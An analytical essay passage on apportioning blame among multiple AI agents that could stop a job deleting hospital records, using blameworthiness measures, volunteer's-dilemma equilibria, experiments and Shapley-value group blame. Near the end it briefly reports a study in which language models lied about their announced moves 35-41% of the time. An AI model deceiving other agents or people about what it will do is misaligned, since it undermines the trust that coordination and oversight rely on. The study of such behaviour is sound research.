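$$\text{blameworthiness of } a \text{ relative to } a' = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}.$$

Here c(a) is the expected cost of an act, and N is a balance parameter that must exceed the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less an act's cost reduces blame. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

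In the hospital case, a is silence, which costs nothing, and a′ is raising the alarm, which costs 10. With ten agents and m = 1, silence raises the probability of the deletion from 0 to 0.13. If N is 100, the cost reduces this increase by a tenth, giving a degree of blameworthiness of 0.12. If N is 20, the cost halves the increase, giving 0.07.

The formula does not include the size of the harm, L, so silence that risks a loss of 100 is no more blameworthy than silence that risks a loss of 20 unless N changes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to depend on the situation, and they accept that the right reduction is somewhat subjective. Setting N equal to L, as in the calculation that gave 0.12, is one way to give a greater harm more weight against the same cost, but they do not require it.

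Leaving cost aside, δ for a silent agent is the probability that it is pivotal, meaning that exactly m − 1 of the others raise the alarm. At m = 1, this equals the degree of blame. At higher thresholds the two measures differ, as these figures for ten agents and p = 0.2 show.

| Alarms needed (m) | Degree of blame | Chance of being pivotal (δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
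| 4 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.0000005 |

At m = 4, the chance that exactly three others raise the alarm is 0.18. The degree of blame gives those cases full weight and also gives partial weight to cases in which fewer than three others do. Blameworthiness gives no weight to the cases with fewer than three, because one more alarm would have changed nothing. With N at 100, the cost lowers blameworthiness further, to 0.16.

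The gap is proportionally widest when all ten must act. The records are then lost if any one agent stays silent, yet each agent has almost no blameworthiness, because it can expect some other agent to stay silent anyway. Sartorio's two workers are the smallest case of this kind. If each gives the other a probability p of pressing the button, the degree of blame for reading the magazine is (1 + p)/2, while δ is p. If each is certain that the other will not press, each has a degree of blame of 1/2 and no blameworthiness. Sartorio rejects the idea that each worker's expected failure excuses the other, so the degree of blame is closer to her judgement here. δ is more useful for deciding what to do, because it is the probability that acting will help.

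Both measures also assign a score to silence that turns out to be harmless. If a colleague raises the alarm in time, an agent that stayed silent at m = 1 still scores 0.13 relative to its earlier beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think moral responsibility requires causation and intention as well as blameworthiness. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) compares its own definition with theirs. Its definition also requires that the action caused the outcome, and that the agent was aware in some way of the possible moral consequences.

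### Two beliefs that excuse silence

An agent can have a low chance of being pivotal for two opposite reasons. It may expect enough others to raise the alarm that the records are safe without its own, or so few that the records are lost even with it. When m = 1, only the first belief can excuse silence, because a single alarm always works.

With ten agents and m = 4, an optimist who expects each colleague to act with probability 0.9 has a chance of being pivotal and a degree of blame that are both below 0.0001. A pessimist who puts that probability at 0.05 has a 0.008 chance of being pivotal but a degree of blame of 0.30. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, both agents have almost no blame. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, the optimist has almost none, but the pessimist's blame cannot fall below 1/4 as long as the deletion is certain, because every silence that contributes to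 the deletion has a degree of responsibility of at least 1/m.

The strength of either excuse depends on how reasonable the belief behind it is. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident is unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. They refuse to judge blame by the driver's own probability, or by that of a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about side effects. The same would apply to an agent that never looked at the incident records. If blame depended on the agent's own beliefs, a developer could reduce it by making the agent overconfident about its colleagues.

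"Someone else will do it" is a reasonable belief if the agent has good evidence about the others. If the hospital had appointed a monitor with a record of raising the alarm in 99 of 100 similar cases, another agent could fairly rely on it, and that agent's degree of blame at m = 1 would be at most about 0.01. Ten agents with equal duties have no such evidence about any one colleague. They also need a reason to think that their colleagues act independently. If the other nine run the same program, they may all raise the alarm or all stay silent. If the probability that all nine act is 0.2, the degree of blame at m = 1 is 0.8 instead of 0.13, and adding more copies does not lower it.

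An agent that is a copy of the same program as the others, with the same inputs, can also treat its own decision as evidence of what they will do. If it is about to stay silent, the others probably are too, which undermines the expectation that made silence seem acceptable. More generally, the expectation that someone else will act is false when everyone relies on it, since nobody raises the alarm if all ten agents leave it to someone else.

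The belief that too few others will act comes true when everyone acts on it. The fishermen's expectation of overfishing came true because each of them acted on it. An agent has a better excuse if its evidence does not depend on such choices. For example, if m = 4 and seven of the other nine agents have crashed, the remaining three cannot save the records. In a model that leaves out the crashed agents, each silence then has a degree of blame of 0. If all nine are running but have been reluctant in the past, a pessimistic agent may be right about them, but its own reluctance also helps make the others pessimistic.

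The default value p = 0.2 raises the same difficulty. An agent can reasonably expect a fifth of its colleagues to act only if a fifth of them would act while expecting the same of their own colleagues. Whether they would depends on what each of them would gain by waiting.

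## Would agents that discount their share all fail to act?

The fear that a group of capable agents would let the records go depends on an argument with three premises:

- An agent's share of responsibility for the harm shrinks as n, the number of potential preventers, grows.
- An agent acts only if its share multiplied by L, the size of the harm, exceeds c, its cost of acting.
- The cost of acting does not shrink along with the share.

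If all three hold, everyone will stay silent once there are enough agents to push the share below c/L, even when the harm is many times greater than the cost of preventing it. But the share may never fall that far. With a harm of 100 and a cost of 10, c/L is 0.1, and a share that levelled off at 0.2 would still be worth acting on.

Economists have had a similar worry for decades. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) quote Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that a larger group is less likely to act to get even a minimal amount of something that benefits all its members. Whether the argument works for the ten agents depends on what "share" means. One alarm is enough to stop the job unless m has another value.

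### Equal shares

The argument succeeds under the simplest rule, which gives each agent an equal share, 1/n, of the harm. This rule produced the tie between harm and cost for ten agents. With eleven, each agent counts only 9.1 of the harm as its own, less than the cost of acting, and stays silent. In general, nobody acts once n exceeds L/c, so making the harm ten times as large would only raise the limit from ten agents to a hundred.

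Apart from any moral objection, the rule is odd because an agent that follows it ignores all evidence about what the others will do. Suppose one of the eleven agents learns that the other ten have already decided to stay silent. Its alarm would now certainly save the records, preventing a harm of 100 with a downside of 10. But there are still eleven potential preventers, so the agent still counts only 9.1 as its share of the harm and stays silent.

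The result also depends on who pays for the alarm. If the hospital charged the cost of each alarm to all eleven agents equally, an agent would compare its 9.1 share of the harm with its 0.9 share of the cost and raise the alarm. The number of agents would no longer matter, because each agent would divide both the harm and the cost by it.

### A fixed belief about the others

An agent could instead use its degree of blame as its share. At m = 1 this is its chance of being pivotal, so it acts only if

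$$L(1-p)^{n-1} > c.$$

With p fixed at 0.2, an agent in a group of ten raises the alarm because 13.4 exceeds 10. An agent in a group of eleven also raises it, because 10.7 exceeds 10. In a group of twelve, the figure falls to 8.6 and the agent stays silent.

If identical agents each expect about a fifth of their colleagues to raise the alarm, all of them raise it in a group of eleven, but none does in a group of twelve. Their expectation is wrong in both cases. Each of the twelve stays silent because it thinks the records have a 91% chance of surviving without its help, so the records are lost.

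At m = 1, the less the agents expect each other to act, the larger the group can be before they all fail to protect the records. If p is 0.5, five agents are enough for none to act. If the agents use the incident records, which put p at 0.02, they all act in groups of up to 114.

When several alarms are necessary, the chance of being pivotal can rise as the group grows. Suppose m = 4, p = 0.2, and an agent's share is the chance that exactly three others act. In a group of four to seven, the agent stays silent because it thinks three other alarms are too unlikely. It acts in groups of eight to 28 and stays silent again from 29 on. The premise that shares shrink as the group grows is therefore false for small groups, and adding an eighth agent to seven silent ones would lead them to act and save the records.

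### Expectations that match behaviour

A belief that turns out false whenever the agents act on it is a poor basis for predicting what they will do. Game theorists usually look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann proposed the relevant game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. All players choose at the same time whether to make a sacrifice, and everyone benefits if at least one does. Each would rather someone else made it, but would make it if certain that nobody else would.

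For the hospital, suppose every agent counts the whole harm L as a loss and acts with the same probability p, independently of the others. An agent that raises the alarm loses c. An agent that stays silent loses L if all the others are silent too, so its expected loss is $L(1-p)^{n-1}$. If acting gave the lower expected loss, every agent would act for certain, and then each would do better to stay silent. If silence gave the lower expected loss, nobody would act, and then each would do better to act. In a symmetric equilibrium, where all agents use the same strategy, the two must therefore be equal:

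$$c = L(1-p)^{n-1}, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-\left(\frac{c}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}.$$

The probability that nobody acts is $(1-p)^n$, which equals $(c/L)^{n/(n-1)}$. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the same derivation in terms of a benefit each player receives. The table applies this formula to a harm of 100 and a cost of 10.

| Number of agents (n) | Chance that each acts | Expected number of alarms | Chance that nobody acts |
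|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 2.3 | 0.098 |

With ten agents, the only belief that could be correct for all of them at once is 0.23, which is close to the default of 0.2.

The premise that shares shrink is only partly true in this equilibrium. An agent on its own is certain to be pivotal. With two agents, each one's chance of being pivotal falls to 0.1, but it stays there as more join because it equals c/L in the equation. As the group grows, each agent becomes less likely to act, by just enough to offset the larger number who might act.

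As a result, total silence never becomes certain. Its probability rises with n but stays below c/L. A bigger harm makes silence less likely, even though the argument was supposed to be most worrying when the harm far exceeds the cost. If the deletion were a harm of 10,000 and an alarm still cost 10, the probability of silence would stay below 0.001 for any number of agents. Multiplying c/L by L shows that the expected harm from total silence is always less than c, the cost of a single alarm.

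The worry has some basis, though, because a single agent would always save the records, while a hundred would lose them almost 10% of the time.

The game also has n equilibria in which exactly one agent acts and the others rely on it. These prevent the harm every time with only one alarm, but the ten agents have the same duties and cannot confer, so it is hard for them to know which one should act. In other equilibria, some agents never act and the rest randomise. If everyone knew that eight particular agents would stay silent, the other two would play the two-agent game, and the probability of losing the records would fall from 0.077 to 0.010.

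Agents are also more likely to act if only one of those who raise the alarm, chosen at random, bears the burden of doing so. Each agent's expected burden is then lower when others are likely to act as well. In the new equilibrium for ten agents, the chance that each acts rises from 0.23 to 0.32, and the probability that none does falls from 0.077 to 0.021. In very large groups, the probability that no one acts levels off just below 0.03.

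The ceiling disappears when stopping the job takes two or more alarms (m ≥ 2). If an agent expects all the others to stay silent, its own alarm would not stop the job, so silence by all is an equilibrium. Sartorio's two workers with their magazines are in such an equilibrium. The same holds for a hundred agents, even if each counts the whole harm as its own, so shrinking shares do not explain this kind of failure and removing agents would not fix it.

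### What groups do in the laboratory

The equilibrium predicts that in larger groups each member is less likely to volunteer and it is more likely that nobody does. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each player received 1 if anyone in the group volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2. Each player therefore lost 0.8 when nobody volunteered, so c/L was 0.25. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but outcomes with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to the prediction.

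*Application*, an online chapter that reanalyses their data, uses a fitted model that gives volunteering rates of 0.67 for pairs, 0.50 for groups of three and 0.20 for groups of twelve. The equilibrium rates are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.12. At the fitted rates, the probability that nobody volunteers falls from 0.13 in groups of three to 0.07 in groups of twelve, whereas at the equilibrium rates it rises from 0.13 to 0.22.

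The fitted model assumes that players make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are less common than cheap ones. A player volunteers with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the expected gain from volunteering compared with not volunteering, and λ measures how sensitive players are to that gain. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain why this reverses the prediction about silence. Even when somebody else is certain to volunteer, doing so unnecessarily loses only 0.2. With λ at about 11, as estimated from the experiment, players still do it about 10% of the time. If each member of a group has at least a 10% chance of volunteering, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does goes to zero as the group grows.

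Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. Her 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia played once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share the equilibrium formula predicts.

| Group size | Volunteered, cost 5 | Predicted, cost 5 | Volunteered, cost 8 | Predicted, cost 8 |
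|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 2% |
| 39 | 23% | 2% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Volunteering did not decline steadily with group size. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher cost. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one, although in equilibrium a group of 15 would have about a 48% chance of having none at the lower cost and 79% at the higher. Only four of the sixteen had more than 15 members, so there is little evidence about very large groups. But with about a fifth of a group of 100 volunteering, a group that size would be extremely unlikely to have no volunteers.

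*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) likewise reports that experiments typically support the prediction that each person is less likely to volunteer in a larger group, but not the prediction that it becomes more likely that nobody volunteers. The number of volunteers required also matters. Kopányi-Peuker cites a study by Murnighan and colleagues, using hypothetical scenarios, in which people became more willing to volunteer when a group of the same size needed more volunteers.

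Some people do not seem to discount at all. Bergstrom and colleagues put participants in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one unlucky member a $10 bonus. Any of the others could offer to give up $1 or $4 so that this member would get most of the missing money. They had 30 seconds, could choose to volunteer at the first possible instant, and knew that only the first volunteer would pay. Someone who only wants the unlucky member helped should wait as long as possible, in case another person pays.

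Bergstrom and colleagues found that between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered immediately, even though others could have done it, depending on the cost and on whether the group would learn who had paid. They conclude that these people wanted to be the one who helped. They estimate that another 15–38% would help only as a last resort, while 17–42% would not help even if nobody else could. If 15% of a population always volunteers, a randomly chosen group of 30 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one such person.

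### Preventing harm and avoiding blame

People who rush to volunteer do not fit the premise that an agent acts only if its share of the harm outweighs the burden of acting. The premise can also be questioned in principle, because an agent might care about the patients rather than its own share of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the limits of their measures with President Truman, who they say was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They add that judging whether the bombing was morally reprehensible also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. An agent that raised the alarm only to keep its degree of blame low would be using the measure for something it was not designed to do.

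When m = 1 and the others act independently, an agent that wants only to prevent the deletion makes the same choice as one that minimises its blame. Raising the alarm would reduce the expected harm from $L(1-p)^{n-1}$ to zero. This reduction is L multiplied by the degree of blame for staying silent, so both agents make the same comparison. At p = 0.2, both stay silent in a group of twelve.

When more than one alarm is necessary, an agent concerned with blame can act differently from one that minimises harm, and sometimes it does better. Suppose that all ten agents must raise the alarm to stop the job and that p is 0.2. An agent's degree of blame for silence is 0.125, so the agent concerned with blame compares 12.5 with 10 and raises the alarm. The agent that minimises harm thinks it has almost no chance of making a difference, so it stays silent. Ten agents concerned with blame would therefore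 save the records, while ten that minimise harm would lose them, even though they care only about saving them.

At m = 1, one can also ask how well a group with a shared aim could do without assigning roles. Suppose all the agents want to minimise the harm, counted once, plus the cost of every alarm. If each acts independently with probability p, the expected total is

$$L(1-p)^n + ncp.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives $L(1-p)^{n-1} = c$, which is also the equation for the symmetric equilibrium. Ten agents with this aim can therefore do no better than p = 0.23, which gives an expected total of 30.3, with 22.6 from alarms and 7.7 from lost records. A single agent known to be in charge would reduce the total to 10. Most of the difference comes from duplicate alarms, and caring more about the patients would not remove it.

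This calculation doesn't apply to Kopányi-Peuker's groups, where every member had 10 euros at stake. An extra volunteer protected many people's payments, so groups gained by volunteering more than the equilibrium predicts. Groups of 15 earned 1.8 times the equilibrium amount at the lower cost and nearly 4.6 times at the higher cost.

### Copies of one model

Human volunteers differ, and their mistakes are at least partly independent, but copies of one AI model with the same inputs and no randomness will all act or all stay silent.

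A group like this can choose only between n alarms and none. If every alarm's cost counts, acting is worthwhile when L exceeds nc, or equivalently when L/n exceeds c. The equal-shares rule therefore gives the right answer for copies that must all act alike. Nine copies should act, because their alarms would cost 90 in total and prevent a harm of 100, but eleven should not, because their alarms would cost 110. An agent that counts only its own cost, and treats its decision as settling what the other copies do, would compare 100 with 10 and act in a group of any size.

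Learning from experience does not solve the problem if identical agents wrongly treat each other as independent. Suppose twelve of them face the same kind of incident many times. Each estimates p, the chance that a given colleague will act, from how often its colleagues have acted before, and raises the alarm if it expects this to save more than 10. If their estimate is below about 0.19, they all act and the estimate rises; if it is above, they all stay silent and it falls.

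The estimate settles near 0.19, which is the equilibrium value for twelve agents. Each agent is then right about how often any one colleague acts. But the twelve either all act or all fail to act, so they lose the records in about 81% of incidents. Twelve independent agents acting at the same rate would lose them in about 8%.

Copies need a way to behave differently. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) defines the problem for agents that share one policy, a rule that determines what an agent does from what it observes. If their observations are equivalent, their behaviour can differ only if their internal states do. Private random numbers would let each of the ten copies act with probability 0.23, as in the equilibrium. If they can also exchange one message, each can broadcast a long random number, and the agent with the lowest number can raise the alarm. That reduces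 the expected total from 30.3 to about 10.

Predicting the other copies is less useful. *Theory of Scene* (2026) compares several methods for coordinating language-model agents without a leader. Agents that acted only on what they all observed chose the same option, even when the task required them to divide the work. Agents that tried to predict each other also had trouble when several targets looked equally good, because an agent that predicts a copy of itself finds the copy just as undecided. An agent in the hospital that asks "would my copy raise the alarm?" has the same difficulty.

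Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested thirteen models by having copies of the same model play one-shot games without communicating. The only information each copy had about the other players was that they ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the outcome of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies often did well in two-player games that rewarded matching. When players had to choose different actions, several of the smaller, openly available models scored below −0.5, while the two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, still scored well above 0 in most kinds of game.

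One of Sinishaw and colleagues' team games is close to the volunteer's dilemma, because the highest effort by any player can help both teams, but making an effort lowers that player's own payoff. Of the eleven models that played it, the best scored 0 and the rest scored lower. The two commercial models were left out of the team games to save money, so the result may not hold for stronger systems. The score also combines two kinds of failure, since copies of a model lose when they all make the effort and when they all avoid it.

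### Seeing each other and acting in turn

The agents would largely avoid this difficulty if they decided one after another and could see earlier alarms. Suppose ten agents decide in a fixed order, and the tenth finds that nobody has raised the alarm. It knows that the outcome depends on it alone, so it compares 100 with 10 and acts. The first nine can foresee this, so they stay silent and leave the tenth to save the records. If there were more agents, the last one would still act.

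The order also rules out the equilibrium in which every agent stays silent when several alarms are necessary. With m = 4, the first six agents can stay silent because four remain. The seventh knows that the last three cannot succeed without its alarm. It also knows that if it acts, each of them will be pivotal in turn, so all four act.

This reasoning requires the last agents to be working when their turn comes. Suppose m = 1 and each agent independently has a 15% chance of being down. The ninth agent then expects a loss of 15 if it leaves the alarm to the tenth, so it acts. The eighth stays silent because the chance that both later agents are down is only about 2%. An agent stays silent only if the chance that no later agent will act is below c/L. The records are therefore lost about 2% of the time, compared with 8% when ten fully reliable agents decide at once. Agents that use equal shares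 would gain nothing from taking turns, because the last of eleven would still count only 9.1 of the harm.

Without a fixed order, agents that can see each other may all wait for someone else to act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to make an investment that would benefit them all, and the round ended as soon as one member invested. About 84% of the groups succeeded, roughly two-thirds of them in the last moments. Members who wait that long face the original problem again, since several must decide without seeing what the others will do. Waiting could also be dangerous in the hospital if the job deletes some records each minute.

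Agents that all want to minimise total losses have no reason to hold out, because it doesn't matter to them which one bears the loss. Copies could each wait for a random time and then raise the alarm unless another already had, so only the one with the shortest wait would act.

A promise to act is weaker evidence than a visible alarm. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine language models in games where agents announced their moves before making them. In the volunteer's dilemma, average lying rates stayed between 35% and 41% for groups of three to ten. Suppose that each promise to raise the alarm fails 40% of the time, independently of the rest, and that the only other agents who might act are those that promised. After hearing two promises, an agent would expect a loss of 16 from staying silent, so it would raise the alarm itself. After a third promise, the expected loss would be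 6.4, and it would leave the alarm to the others.

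## Blaming the group and dividing the blame

Agents that can agree on an order or exchange random numbers have an easy way to prevent a harm together. If they don't use it, there is a case for blaming the group, even when no member could have expected to make a difference alone. Friedenberg and Halpern define how much blame a group deserves and then divide it among the members.

### What the group could have arranged

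In their problem case, a hundred fishermen share a lake that loses its fish if at least ten of them overfish. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, each is almost blameless because he correctly expected ten others to overfish anyway. The measure varies only one fisherman's act and assumes the other ninety-nine act as he expected, so it ignores that a group could have changed what many of them did.

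Friedenberg and Halpern therefore compare two epistemic states instead of two acts. E₁ gives the probabilities of what the fishermen do without further coordination. E₂ gives the probabilities that would have held if some of them had organised, for example to install sensors that record each catch or to persuade politicians to limit catches. Such a step counts as available even if the fishermen did not want to pay for it.

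A full model of these steps would be very hard to build, partly because they have side effects. A boat trip meant to make the fishermen feel responsible for the lake might also pollute it. So the definition leaves the steps out and attaches a cost directly to each epistemic state that a group could bring about. For a group S, the cost c(S, E) covers the coordination needed to reach E and the expected cost of what the members then do. The formulas follow the ones for a single agent:

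$$\delta = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr\nolimits_{E_1}(\text{harm}) - \Pr\nolimits_{E_2}(\text{harm})\bigr)$$

$$\text{group blameworthiness of } S = \delta \times \frac{N-\max\bigl(c(S,E_2)-c(S,E_1),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

N is the same balance parameter as before. The group's score is the highest value among all the E₂ that the group could have reached at a finite cost. A larger group always scores at least as high as any smaller group within it, because the larger group could have done whatever the smaller one could.

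In the lake example, suppose sensors would have cut each fisherman's chance of overfishing to 5%, independently of the others. The chance that ten or more overfish would have dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.03, so δ is 0.97. If the sensors cost a quarter of N, the hundred fishermen have a group blameworthiness of 0.73. If no two of them speak the same language, so that organising would cost almost as much as N, their group blameworthiness is close to 0.

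A group has no single set of beliefs, so someone has to choose whose probabilities and costs go into the formula. Friedenberg and Halpern allow using either one member's or the ones society considers reasonable.

### Three axioms and the Shapley value

To divide the group's blame, they propose three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' degrees of blame add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
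- **Symmetry.** Renaming the agents does not change how much blame each one gets.
- **Strong Monotonicity.** If an agent adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as it does in another, its own degree is at least as high in the former.

Efficiency applies only to the full set of agents. Five of the hundred fishermen could not have saved the lake by themselves, so their blame as a group of five may be 0, even though each has some blame as a member of the full hundred.

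What an agent j adds to a group is its marginal contribution, the group's blameworthiness with j minus its blameworthiness without j. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value satisfies all three axioms. Writing gb(S) for the blameworthiness of group S, agent j's degree is

$$\sum_{S \ni j} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[gb(S)-gb(S\setminus\{j\})\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which j joins immediately after the other members of S. The formula therefore gives j's average marginal contribution when the group forms one agent at a time in a random order.

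An example with two agents shows why the axioms leave no other choice. Suppose that A alone could have lowered the risk by 0.2, B alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.8, all at no cost. Then 0.2 of the 0.8 required both of them. If only that joint part existed, A and B would be interchangeable, and each would get 0.1. Adding the 0.2 that A could have achieved alone does not change B's marginal contributions, so B keeps 0.1 by Strong Monotonicity, and the extra goes to A by Efficiency, which brings A to 0.3. Adding B's 0.4 leaves A at 0.3 for the same reason and raises B to 0.5. Averaging over orders gives the same result, since A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, an average of 0.3.

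If the hundred fishermen are identical, dividing a group blameworthiness of 0.73 among them gives each one 0.0073. Friedenberg and Halpern objected to a measure that left every fisherman with almost no blame, but their own measure can never give any of these fishermen more than 0.01. It is still an improvement, because the small amounts now add up to a group that is clearly to blame.

### A committee of seven

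Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the method with a committee of seven, which passes a bill if at least four members vote for it. The members all think it would be better for the bill to pass, but some have outside reasons to vote against it, such as the opinions of their constituents. Members 1 to 5 vote no and the bill fails.

Agent 1 believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any group of members could apply social pressure, and that each member who joined in would cost the group 100 and raise everybody's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. If she was in the group, she could also switch her own vote for a further 2,000. Agents 2 to 5 each differ from her in one belief about costs or chances, while agent 6 differs only in her vote.

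| Agent | Difference from agent 1 | Group blameworthiness | Agent's own degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | switching her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | she voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Friedenberg and Halpern do not give N for this example, but 5,000 reproduces all the figures in the table. According to agent 1's beliefs, pressure from all seven would have raised the others' chance of voting yes to 95% and lowered the probability of failure by 0.453. That pressure would have cost 700, or 14% of N, so the group scores 0.390.

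The best plan for the whole committee leaves agent 1's vote as it is, because pressure alone would almost certainly have been enough, so agents 1 and 2 get the same group figure. In small groups, pressure achieves less and agent 1's own vote matters more. Acting alone, she would have done best to apply pressure and switch her vote, which gives her 0.196 as a group of one when N is 5,000. Agent 2, for whom switching was less of a burden, gets 0.298. The Shapley value includes these small groups in its average, so agent 2 gets more blame. Since the total is fixed, the other members get less, about 0.045 each by agent 2's beliefs compared with 0.053 by agent 1's.

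Agent 3's beliefs reduce the group's blame but increase her own. If pressure works less well, the committee could have done less to save the bill. Pressure from those who joined before her would also have left more of the risk for her to remove, so her marginal contributions to most groups are larger. An agent can therefore be more to blame because its colleagues had weaker means of preventing the harm.

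Agent 6 voted for the bill but still gets a score of 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 0 for anyone who voted yes and 1/2 for each of the five who voted no, because the bill got only two votes and needed two more. The committee scores are much lower partly because they divide a total. They are also based on beliefs held before the vote, when the bill seemed more likely than not to pass.

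### The ten agents as a group

The method gives the following figures for the hospital if coordination is free and a group controls only its own members' alarms. For the first figures, alarms also cost nothing.

If it is certain that nobody will act, any group of at least m agents could have saved the records, so the full group has a blameworthiness of 1. When the group forms one agent at a time, only the agent that brings its size to m raises its blameworthiness. Each agent does this in a tenth of the orders, so each gets 1/10 of the blame, whether stopping the job takes one alarm, four or all ten. The degree of responsibility in these three cases is 1, 1/4 and 1/10.

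More generally, if a agents raised the alarm and this was too few, each silent agent's share is

$$\frac{1}{n-a}, \quad\text{compared with a degree of responsibility of}\quad \frac{1}{m-a}.$$

Each silent agent's share of the blame now depends on how many agents could have helped prevent the harm, not on how many alarms were required. Efficiency fixes the total blame at 1, and Symmetry splits it equally among the agents that stayed silent. When one alarm is enough (m = 1), a hundred silent agents get 1/100 each, although any of them could have stopped the job alone. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, does not shrink as the number of silent agents grows.

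A silent agent's share still falls when its colleagues behave worse. At m = 4, the share is 1/7 if three agents raise the alarm and 1/10 if those three stay silent too. The degree of responsibility falls more between the same two cases, from 1 to 1/4.

The threshold matters again if alarms have a cost. With c = 10 and N = 200, the share is 0.095 when one alarm is enough, 0.08 when four are necessary and 0.05 when all ten are. The share falls because a higher threshold raises the group's total cost of preventing the harm.

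An agent that is unsure what its colleagues will do can use the same method with its own beliefs. If it knows it will stay silent and gives each of the other nine a 0.2 chance of acting, its share is the average of 1/(n − a) over the possible values of a, weighted by their probabilities, counting 0 whenever the others save the records.

| Alarms needed (m) | Chance of being pivotal | Degree of blame | Group blameworthiness | Agent's share |
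|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0000005 | 0.125 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

The method deals well with the excuse that too few others will act, because it compares the group's conduct with what all the agents could have done. When all ten alarms are necessary, an agent's chance of being pivotal is almost zero, but its share of the group's blame is 0.125. At m = 4, the pessimist who expected each colleague to act with probability 0.05 had a 0.008 chance of being pivotal, but now gets a 0.11 share of the blame.

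Dividing the blame strengthens the excuse that someone else will act. At m = 1, the group's blameworthiness is only 0.13 because the agent thought the records would probably survive, and the agent gets a tenth of that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, before any reduction for cost, would give the agent the full 0.13. If agents weighted a harm of 100 by their share of the group's blame and compared the result with a cost of 10, they would all stay silent in any group of five or more. When they weighted the harm by the degree of blame, they all stayed silent only in groups of twelve or more.

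Free coordination is also a generous assumption for agents that cannot find out what the others are doing. Suppose they cannot coordinate at all and nobody else will act. At m = 1 nothing changes, since a single agent needs no help. From m = 2 upwards, no group could have changed the outcome, so nobody has any blame. Sartorio's two workers, who sat in separate rooms with no time to confer, would both score 0, though she holds both responsible for the explosion. One could reply that the workers' instructions had already coordinated them at no further cost, in which case each gets 1/2. The same reply would work for agents under standing orders to report faulty jobs. But the result then depends on whether an instruction that everyone ignores counts as coordination, which the formula does not specify.

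### Rival rules for decisions over time

Committees vote once, but AI agents usually act many times, and each act changes what the others can do next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study agents that share a reward and move through a series of states. The loss to be explained is the difference between the expected total reward under the best joint policy and under the one the agents followed. For each group, they calculate how much of this loss it could have recovered by behaving as well as possible while everyone else carried on as before. They compare five rules for turning these amounts into blame:

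- Marginal contribution gives each agent the amount that it could have recovered alone.
- The Shapley value averages what an agent would have added to the recovery over all orders.
- The Banzhaf index averages the same additions over all groups of other agents, counting each group equally.
- Max-efficient rationality distributes as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have recovered.
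- Average participation divides what each group could have recovered equally among those of its members that can make a difference to some group, and then averages over all groups.

These rules give very different results in the hospital case. The table shows each agent's blame when all ten stay silent, as a fraction of the loss, counting only the lost records.

| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
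|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.164 | 0.002 |
| Max-efficient rationality, divided equally | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.083 | 0.0001 |

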